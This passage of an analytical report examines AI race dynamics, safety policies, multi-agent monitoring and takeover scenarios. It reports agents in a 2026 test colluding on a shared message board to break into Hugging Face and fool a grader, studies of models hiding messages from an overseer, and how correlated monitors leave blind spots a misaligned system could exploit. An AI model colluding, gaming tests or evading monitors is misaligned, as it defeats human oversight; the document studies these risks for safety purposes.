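| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

Two Claude models were fairly cautious over the first five rounds. Sonnet 5 made unsafe choices 22 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time. Opus 5 responded to the risk much as the researchers had expected people to, choosing unsafely nearly every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

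A rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Sonnet 5 did, but it predicted very little of what GPT-5-nano did. GPT-5.4-nano also hardly responded to its rival, even though it was unsafe about as often as people were.

Pham and colleagues tested larger races with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies, although GPT-5.4-nano's was far higher in all of these races than with a single rival.

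That jump is weak evidence that a second rival causes recklessness, because the team did not run a matching race with two companies. Larger races also had longer instructions and different payoffs. In a round where every company is safe, four companies each earn nothing, and five each lose points. The team also ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and race size.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a round changed the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about what a player should expect to earn. The larger models may do better, but the paper does not report this test for them.

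Instructions affected the models' choices more than rivals did. Describing the company's executive in the prompt as very tolerant of risk instead of very cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies ever delegate such decisions to AI, the results will probably depend more on what managers tell it than on how many competitors the company has.

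### Promises that depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. But if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this clause as one of the revision's improvements.

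A sensible argument for the clause is that guarding a second model prevents little if anyone can get help with a biological weapon from an unguarded one. But the clause ties OpenAI's standard to that of the least careful developer, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI promises to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should at least find out about it.

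The same revision removed persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the dangers the framework covers. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It did not attribute the change to competitors, and a company without any could have made the same change for the same reason.

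Anthropic has blamed competition more openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with more flexible responses. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

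This is the best evidence that rivalry has weakened a safety promise, because the company gave rivalry as its reason. Tan's model of two firms would also predict it, since a firm that expects its rival to go ahead anyway gains little by waiting. But rivalry may not be the real reason. The old pledge would have required Anthropic to stop unless it could be certain of safety. Any company might find that requirement impossible to keep, and blaming competitors is easier than admitting it. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop commitments if others did not make similar ones, so the pledge was always less firm than it sounded.

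In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. But he also credits the original policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and notes that California and New York later used the idea in laws. Rivals evidently copied Anthropic's caution here, though not its promise to pause.

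### Shorter tests and ignored warnings

Written promises matter less than what companies do before a release, but the evidence about what they do is thinner. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's announcement from the same period may partly explain this. The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up.

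Automated tests can be faster without being worse, and a small update may not need months of study. But developers also compete by releasing often. Shorter reviews aren't enough to show whether developers are cutting corners without some measure of what those reviews missed.

Reports from 2026 are more worrying, though they don't show that pressure from rivals was to blame either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

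After its agents broke into Hugging Face that month, OpenAI became stricter in at least one way. It introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that overhead applied to all of a company's computing, and computing power doubled every six months as in Gan's model, the monitoring would put the company about a month and a half behind a rival that skipped it, a substantial delay when the leading developers are so close together.

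OpenAI also used its strictest category for the first time when *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified its model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards than "High". With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards that begin with sealed test environments during research, well before a model's release.

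The timing suggests that a public failure can make a company more cautious even while it is racing, and that OpenAI could have been more cautious before July but chose not to be.

### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should also check the monitoring, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

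The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Such standards could reduce what a firm loses by testing thoroughly, because its competitors would have to do the same. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. No Chinese developer signed it. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start".

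None of the four layers of checks limits how fast companies may develop AI or how capable it may become, although Gan's model suggests that safety requirements achieve far less without a speed limit. Under the accord, auditors also report their findings to each company's own board, so rivals might not learn whether a competitor had cut corners or been careful. They would then have little more reason than before to hold back.

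Some outside assessors can tell the public more. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. About a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

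One company matched the other's offer within weeks, which looks like competition on safety. But both had just promised outside audits in the accord, and OpenAI was under pressure over the July break-in, so it may have been planning the step anyway. Delays in publication matter because, as Fudenberg and Koh found, firms can sustain a safe pace only if they learn soon enough when a rival speeds up.

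On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

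For a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p]

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, and N is the number of words. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were picking at random from ten words. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A limit would therefore set how low a model's perplexity could go before its lab had to prove its safeguards.

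Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit and still build a dangerous model.

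Kaplan's objection is serious because a limit on the wrong quantity would redirect the race instead of slowing it. A mixture of tests would be harder to game but also harder to agree on, since each lab would prefer a measure that made its rivals look closer to the limit. Even so, two leading competitors were publicly discussing how to restrain each other, and one had released its numbers to help, though they had not agreed on a limit by early December.

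### Would a lone developer do the same?

Rivalry has probably made developers less willing to promise to stop. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's revised policy both refer directly to competitors, and neither would make sense for a company that had none. It is much less certain that rivalry has made anyone test less or ignore more warnings, because a lone developer would also have reasons to do both. It would want revenue sooner, its managers might be overconfident, and safety staff would still cost money.

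Investors can also put pressure on a company that has no competitors. Basu reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expected shareholders to make such decisions harder. Some failures may also come from the technology. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment, so either all three were rushing or these models are hard to contain.

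An experiment could separate the effect of rivalry from impatience to win the prize by having some participants play alone. Researchers would record a real competitor's progress in an earlier race and give it to each lone player as a target to beat, without mentioning another company. The prize and the risk would stay the same, so if people took fewer risks against the target than against a visible rival, the difference would come from facing a competitor. Comparing both groups with a third, which received the prize however slowly it moved, would show how much of the recklessness came from the race as a whole. To test whether the number of rivals matters, researchers would also need groups with two and four rivals and the same payoffs for playing safe.

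For real companies, the most useful comparison is between a developer's releases when a rival is close and its releases when none is. Suppose a company's tests last 40 days when its nearest rival is six months behind and 25 days when the rival is one month behind. If tests of its products without a close competitor fell from 40 days to 30 over the same period, better automation could explain ten of the fifteen days lost, leaving at most five for rivalry. The embedded assessors could collect these figures and record which planned tests the company cancelled and what its managers knew about competitors' release dates at the time. They would also need to count the precautions that the company copied from a rival, because a lone developer would have had nobody to copy.

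## Would many AI systems keep one another in check?

A world with many developers also has many AI systems, which might restrain one another even if their makers don't. The hope is that if the systems have different owners and goals, a misaligned one that tries to seize power will face others about as capable as itself. They could notice the attempt, warn people and help stop it. This argument goes further than the political case for plurality, in which people and companies do the checking. It doesn't require every system to be aligned, because even a system with bad goals has a reason to stop a rival from taking everything.

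### What the hope requires

The systems must not all fail in the same way, as they might if their developers shared the same flawed methods.

The systems also need comparable strength to keep one another in check. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, points out that a player with a large advantage in intelligence could predict its opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent didn't know about. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks defenders could win in many settings if good actors had much more computing power than bad ones. This condition is stricter than rough equality, and it would not hold if a misaligned system led the field.

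Each system must also expect to gain more by opposing a takeover than by joining it. Suppose humans control 60 per cent of the world's resources and two misaligned systems control 20 per cent each. One proposes that they take over together and split everything equally. If the other refuses and helps the humans, it keeps its 20 per cent. Joining would give it 50 per cent if the takeover succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it should join if it thinks the chance of success is above 40 per cent. Humans could raise that threshold to 60 per cent by promising it 30 per cent of the world's resources for its help, provided it believed them. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal like this that harms humans.

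Having more systems makes a plot harder to keep secret. If the plotter has to approach ten others, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of warning people, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. But if the ten are copies of one model and all respond alike, the chance is still 10 per cent.

### Five monitors with one blind spot

The same problem affects AI systems whose job is to check others. Suppose five monitors inspect an AI's work, and each misses 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only one fault in 100,000 gets past all five. If they share a blind spot and all miss the same tenth of the faults, the five together catch no more than one would alone.

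Real monitors would probably fall somewhere in between. A simple model is:

chance that all miss a fault = b + (1 − b)qⁿ

Here b is the share of faults in a blind spot that all the monitors share, q is the chance that a monitor misses any other fault, and n is the number of monitors. If 2 per cent of faults are in the blind spot, q has to be about 8.2 per cent for each monitor to miss 10 per cent overall. All five monitors then miss about one fault in 50, which is 2,000 times the rate for independent monitors. Adding another 50 monitors would hardly lower that rate. A misaligned system that discovered the blind spot could confine its misconduct to it, and the monitors would then catch almost nothing.

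Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

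Some of this agreement may be harmless. Certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and if the answer key contains mistakes, the best models will agree on correct answers that are marked wrong. But shared errors also distort how models grade each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51 per cent right and the smaller Qwen model got 41 per cent.

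The bias extended beyond models from the judge's own developer. After accounting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A judge is unlikely to recognise a mistake it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters make errors of the same typical size, averaging their forecasts cuts the mean squared error by 53 per cent when the correlation is 0.2, but by only 15 per cent when it is 0.77.

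None of these studies tested whether different models miss the same deliberate misconduct, and they used older models than today's best. Still, a developer has good reason to doubt that monitors from three companies would be independent checks. People may complement an AI monitor better than another AI would. In a discussion of computer security, Barak notes that humans and AI fail in different ways, so combining them could be safer than relying on either alone.

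Monitors can also become less independent after they start work. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging for themselves. They are writing about agents within one organisation, but the remedy would be similar elsewhere, with each monitor giving its verdict before it sees the others'.

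### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of AI groups into three types. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though cooperation would have left them all better off. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete or to check each other.

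To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 to choose how a car should make way for an emergency vehicle. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Another model described each scene to both. The pair failed to clear a path in two of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 after it.

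Each model followed a sensible rule, but the two rules were incompatible. Two companies' security systems could obstruct each other in the same way, for example if one shut down a hacked computer that the other was using to trace the attacker. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as AI gets better at communicating. But they think conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become better at pursuing their own interests.

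Their example of conflict is GovSim, a test that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Groups of language model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution, and each agent could take more for itself at the risk of ruining the resource for everyone. The best of the 15 models tested preserved the resource in only 54 per cent of runs. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

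In another experiment from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries. All five models they tried escalated conflicts, even from a neutral start. Newer models may behave better, but both results matter because a balance of power among AI systems would protect people only if it were fairly peaceful. Rival systems could prevent each other from taking over and still wreck the farmland, power grids and water supplies that people depend on.

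Collusion is the most direct threat to mutual checking. Motwani and colleagues tested whether one model could pass a secret to another in harmless-looking text while an equally capable model read everything. Without training for the task, GPT-4 did this undetected 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent, while the much older GPT-2 could not do it. The models did better when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, as two copies of one model might. But the researchers had told the models to hide messages, so the experiment does not show how inclined they are to collude on their own.

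There is evidence from German petrol stations that programs with rival owners may collude without instructions. Many stations adopted pricing software from 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that this raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all markets with any competition. The difference suggests that collusion is harder among many sellers than between two, which favours having many AI systems. However, such programs can learn to keep prices high only by reacting to each other's prices, so an inspector who read their messages might find no sign of collusion. The rules proposed for patchwork AGI would face the same difficulty.

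AI systems may also be better than people at keeping a bargain. Hammond and colleagues explain that software agents might inspect one another's code or make commitments that others can verify. This could prevent wars between them, but it would also help misaligned systems trust each other in a plot against humans. Similar systems may have another reason to cooperate, since an agent that knows its counterpart reasons just as it does may expect them both to make the same choice, whether to cooperate or to betray.

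### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of one another in a shared software store and turned part of it into a message board.

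About 1,200 agents used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to try to learn how the test was scored. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part.

Their cooperation was imperfect but impressive. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. Agents could veto each other's plans, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Several ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. METR believes the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

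The agents almost entirely failed to keep one another in check. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One judged it malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, and the agent that had proposed it dropped it. But no agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered doing so. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would have done so is about six in a million. Either their decisions were closely correlated or each agent was extremely unlikely to report. Some remarked that they had no obvious way to contact anyone, so a simple reporting channel might have helped.

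All or nearly all of the agents came from one developer. About 95 per cent ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and the rest on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Systems from competing companies would have less in common, so the incident is only weak evidence that rivals would join forces. It is much stronger evidence against counting many copies of one or two models as separate checks on one another.

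### Is misalignment "bounded"?

Barak's essay, from the same month, gives a reason to expect AI monitors to work anyway. He argues that the misalignment of current models is bounded, meaning that a model's failures at a task are still related to that task. The model might cheat or break an obvious rule to finish, but it does not pretend to work while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. A monitor has a different task from the model it watches, and the two share no hidden goal, so they have no reason to collude. If so, more monitoring does improve the chance of catching a fault, and developers can use monitors as strong as the model they watch, or stronger, instead of weaker ones that they trust more.

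The agents' motives in July mostly fit this description. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. They also wrongly believed that an AI grader would read the records of their work, and they put a lot of effort into fooling it. They treated this supposed monitor as an opponent, as Barak would predict.

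But the agents did not need a secret, unrelated goal to work together, because cheating on the same test gave them a shared goal. Barak's argument is about a model and a monitor with different tasks, so it offers little reassurance about hundreds of agents with the same task. His view also doesn't easily explain the sacrifices, because an agent that gives up its own chance of passing to help others is not just pursuing its task too eagerly. A monitor similarly inclined to help its peers might be lenient with them.

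No agent on the board had the job of monitoring the others, so the attack did not test Barak's main claim. METR's investigation came closer. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model uncovered a lot, which supports Barak. But it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. Even the finding that 97 of the 100 agents wanted to learn about the scoring program depends on AI analysis that METR had no time to check carefully.

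Barak expects careful monitoring to reveal any change in misalignment as AI becomes more capable, but he does not claim that misalignment will stay bounded. Monitoring is less reassuring if the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, because the same training could change both at once.

Developers could test whether monitors share blind spots by planting known faults. Suppose they plant 1,000, and each of two monitors misses 100. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, about ten faults should get past both. If 80 do, the second monitor adds very little, and the developer should look for one that works differently. Such tests can find only the blind spots that people think to look for, and a monitor that recognised a planted fault might report it while ignoring real ones.

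## How likely each future is, and which catastrophe experts fear most

AI systems can keep one another in check only while several are about equally strong. Whether they stay that way depends mainly on how long takeoff lasts, how much a lead helps its holder extend it, and how quickly rivals pick up new ideas.

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which takeoff lasts a year and a six-month lead is decisive. The leading AI takes nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become a strong superintelligence. By then its closest rival is still three months short of driving most of its own improvement. If every stage took ten times as long, a six-month lead would leave the rival almost as capable as the leader. When the leader became superintelligent, after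 ten years, the rival would have been driving most of its own improvement for two years and would need only another six months to become superintelligent too.

A lead can also grow once AI does much of the research. Suppose two companies are six months apart, and AI makes research four times as fast once a company reaches a certain level. In the six months before its rival reaches that level, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. The rival is still six months behind, but the difference in what their AI can do has quadrupled. If the rival can copy each advance after two months, by hiring the leader's staff or studying its products, the difference shrinks to eight months of progress at the old pace. The leader can limit this copying by keeping its best model in house.

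### The polarity model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely a single winner is, given that at least one AI plans strategically and seeks power. Their basic model has two such systems and four parameters, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from an AI's creation until it acts freely and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
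- Attack time is how long the first AI then needs to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival.
- Defence time is how long the second AI needs, after its own takeoff, to protect itself.

The first AI can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second is safe after the lag, its takeoff time and its defence time. The model assumes that both take off equally fast, so takeoff time cancels out, and there is a single winner if:

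attack time < lag time + defence time

If the defence starts after a six-month lag and takes one month, an attack that takes two months succeeds, but one that takes a year fails.

Despite Bostrom's example, takeoff speed has no effect in this model, because an attack either works or fails, with odds that don't depend on how much stronger the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the course of takeoff would matter if relative strength affected those odds. Speed could also change the model's other terms, since an AI that is improving very fast might prepare in two months an attack that would otherwise take it a year.

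The formula also means that a close race does not guarantee a multipolar outcome. If defence takes longer than attack, the first AI wins even if the second is only a day behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this fairly likely, because computer security seems to favour attackers until defenders invest heavily. They therefore recommend giving defenders a head start.

In 2026, Anthropic let partners use its model Mythos to find and fix bugs before the public release. In June, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This is an encouraging sign that defenders may have time to prepare, although a hostile AI would not give anyone early access.

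The model's probabilities vary widely with its inputs. If the lag is expected to last months, but attacks and defences only days, the chance of a single winner is at least 92 per cent. If attacks typically take twice as long as the lag and ten times as long as the defence, the chance can be as low as 0.3 per cent. Both figures are illustrations, and nobody knows how long an attack by a superintelligence would take.

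Later versions of the model let each AI decide whether to attack. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead has a good reason to defend itself instead, because a faster rival might disable it while it prepares to strike. Having many rivals also discourages attack, since an AI must defeat all of them to win. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance against each, it would have only a 33 per cent chance of beating all five in a group of five rivals. These versions assume that the systems cannot make deals. Trade might give a leader reason to keep a deal, which would make a single winner less likely.

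Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome. If a tenth of all AI systems were aligned, a single winner would have a 10 per cent chance of being on humanity's side, whereas a large population would almost certainly include some allies. They concede that humans could still die in a long war between the systems. The argument also fails if all developers make the same mistake.

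### How close the leaders are

AI models now hold the lead for much less time than in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with each leader staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. Anthropic's Fable 5 took first place in mid-2026 with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. The top score rose about 13 more points by early December, so a one-point lead equaled roughly two weeks of progress.

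The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed warned in November that they might fall up to nine months behind (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, 2026). Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is much lower, so the gap depends on how one measures it. Hacking ability may matter more than a general score for a sudden attack, and Barry estimated that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in that ability.

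*AI 2027* gave its leading company an advantage of three to nine months. The AI Futures Project later wrote that the real race looked closer, with a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies. In July 2026 the same team said it did not expect whoever "wins the race" to have much of a lead.

This evidence supports forecasts with several comparable developers, at least for the near future. It is weaker evidence about the end of takeoff, because it comes mostly from years when AI only assisted researchers. The fictional Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, a two-month lead would equal almost nine years of progress at the old rate.

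### What researchers said in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is the best-known attempt to compare kinds of catastrophe. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely it was that each of several scenarios had happened. Of those researchers, 75 replied.

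One scenario was a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two were the slow and sudden failures described in Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The others were a war that would not have become catastrophic without AI, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios".

None of the five scenarios stood out. Their median probabilities were between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and their averages between 15 and 18 per cent. "Other scenarios" had a median of 20 per cent and an average of 25. Someone with no opinion who divided the total evenly among the six options would give each about 17 per cent.

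But the researchers did have opinions, and they disagreed. Almost two thirds gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. For the single hostile AI, a quarter of respondents said 5 per cent or less and another quarter said 20 or more. Few were confident in their answers, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0, for random answers, to 6, for complete certainty.

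The survey may overstate how likely experts think multipolar catastrophes are, because only the hostile AI requires a single winner, and people tend to give a category more probability when a list divides it into more items. A better sign of changing opinion is that 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for the hostile AI since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that many may simply have come to think something else would happen first.

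The survey had other weaknesses, some of which its authors pointed out. The scenarios overlapped, and the definition of catastrophe could include a disaster that AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The survey offered no separate option for a coup. It also predates Critch's production web and the theory of gradual disempowerment, either of which might have drawn answers away from "other scenarios".

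Two later surveys collected estimates of the total risk instead. In a large survey by AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance of extinction from human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a more pessimistic and mostly junior group, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10 per cent chance of "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. If the total risk were 10 per cent and a particular scenario made up 12 per cent of it, that scenario would have about a 1 per cent chance. Because the shares are so uncertain, preparing for only one kind of catastrophe would be a mistake.

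### Barak's "hot mess"

Boaz Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* sorts bad outcomes into overlapping families. The first is catastrophic misuse, mainly through hacking or weapons of mass destruction. The second is misaligned AI that disempowers people or harms them on a huge scale. In the third, power becomes concentrated in a few humans, because of extreme inequality or because someone uses AI to turn a democracy into a dictatorship. In the fourth, AI shifts the balance of power between countries so that authoritarian states dominate democracies.

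He calls the last family a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up to disaster. He thinks the transition to advanced AI will more likely than not go well, but if it goes badly, a hot mess is his best guess for how. He compares this scenario to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, which slows the construction of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their richest clients. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the American government panics and restricts all new models. The best systems are then available only inside the labs and for national security. China stops releasing open models and begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side strikes first because it believes it has a large but temporary advantage.

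No single step in Barak's example is a catastrophe, and several are attempts to prevent one. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk is similar, but Barak's example ends in a deliberate attack, which better diplomacy might still prevent after much else had gone wrong.

Barak defines the hot mess partly as "none of the above", and a category that broad is easier to get right than a narrow one. "Other scenarios" also came first in the 2020 survey. His guess is therefore plausible, but it doesn't help much in predicting which failures to expect. It is most useful as a warning against treating the scenarios as alternatives, since one can lead to another. Preventing any one of them may also make others less likely.

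### Races that end with one winner

Many futures shift between multipolar and unipolar. The AI Futures Project expects a close race but also fears that a tiny group could end up in sole control of superintelligence. Both can happen if progress becomes so fast that even a short lead is decisive.

A balance can also last for years and then fail. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that humanity might survive with a handful of superintelligences controlled by different governments, but not indefinitely. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that one side would win decisively, the balance would probably survive the first decade, but after 20 years the chance that somebody had won would be 64 per cent. If a winner could then keep its position permanently, a forecast of a multipolar world would mean little without a date.

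Conversely, a leader may lose its advantage when a rival steals its AI model or hires its researchers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model allows only one round of attack and defence, so it cannot represent either kind of reversal.

Some scenario sets cover both kinds of future but include no estimate of how likely each is. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, combines fast or gradual progress with centralised or decentralised development. The think tank chose its five scenarios, each with two endings, for variety as well as plausibility. One of them, "Plateau", in which progress levels off by late 2026, is already out of date. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 on the narrower question of whether democracies keep their lead over China in AI. It mainly worries that democracies might lose, whereas in most multipolar scenarios the danger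 is the contest itself.

### Control or distribution?

Measures against one catastrophe can make another more likely. Barak describes this as a conflict between control and distribution. Governments can reserve the best models for themselves and trusted users, or restrict open-weight models and published research. This makes misuse harder but leaves the most powerful AI with a few people whom others may be unable to restrain. Wide access helps citizens resist those people but also helps terrorists.

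The Centre for Future Generations gives examples of both dangers. In "Decentralised mayhem", a group strips the safeguards from a freely available model, and criminals use it against shops, transport networks and local governments. Governments respond by banning the publication of large models, and small firms have to buy protection from closed developers. In "Big AI", a crisis over faked videos pushes the United States towards restricting open models by 2027. A few companies take over the market, and in one ending even governments cannot challenge them. In both scenarios, misuse leads to restrictions that strengthen large AI companies, so people who mainly fear concentrated power also have good reason to prevent misuse.

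The right balance may differ between technologies. Barak favours wide access for computer security, because AI could do the work of the round-the-clock security staff that a hospital or city hall cannot afford. He is less sure that defenders have the advantage in biology. Models that refuse dangerous questions can delay access to the information, but he expects open models to make it available eventually.

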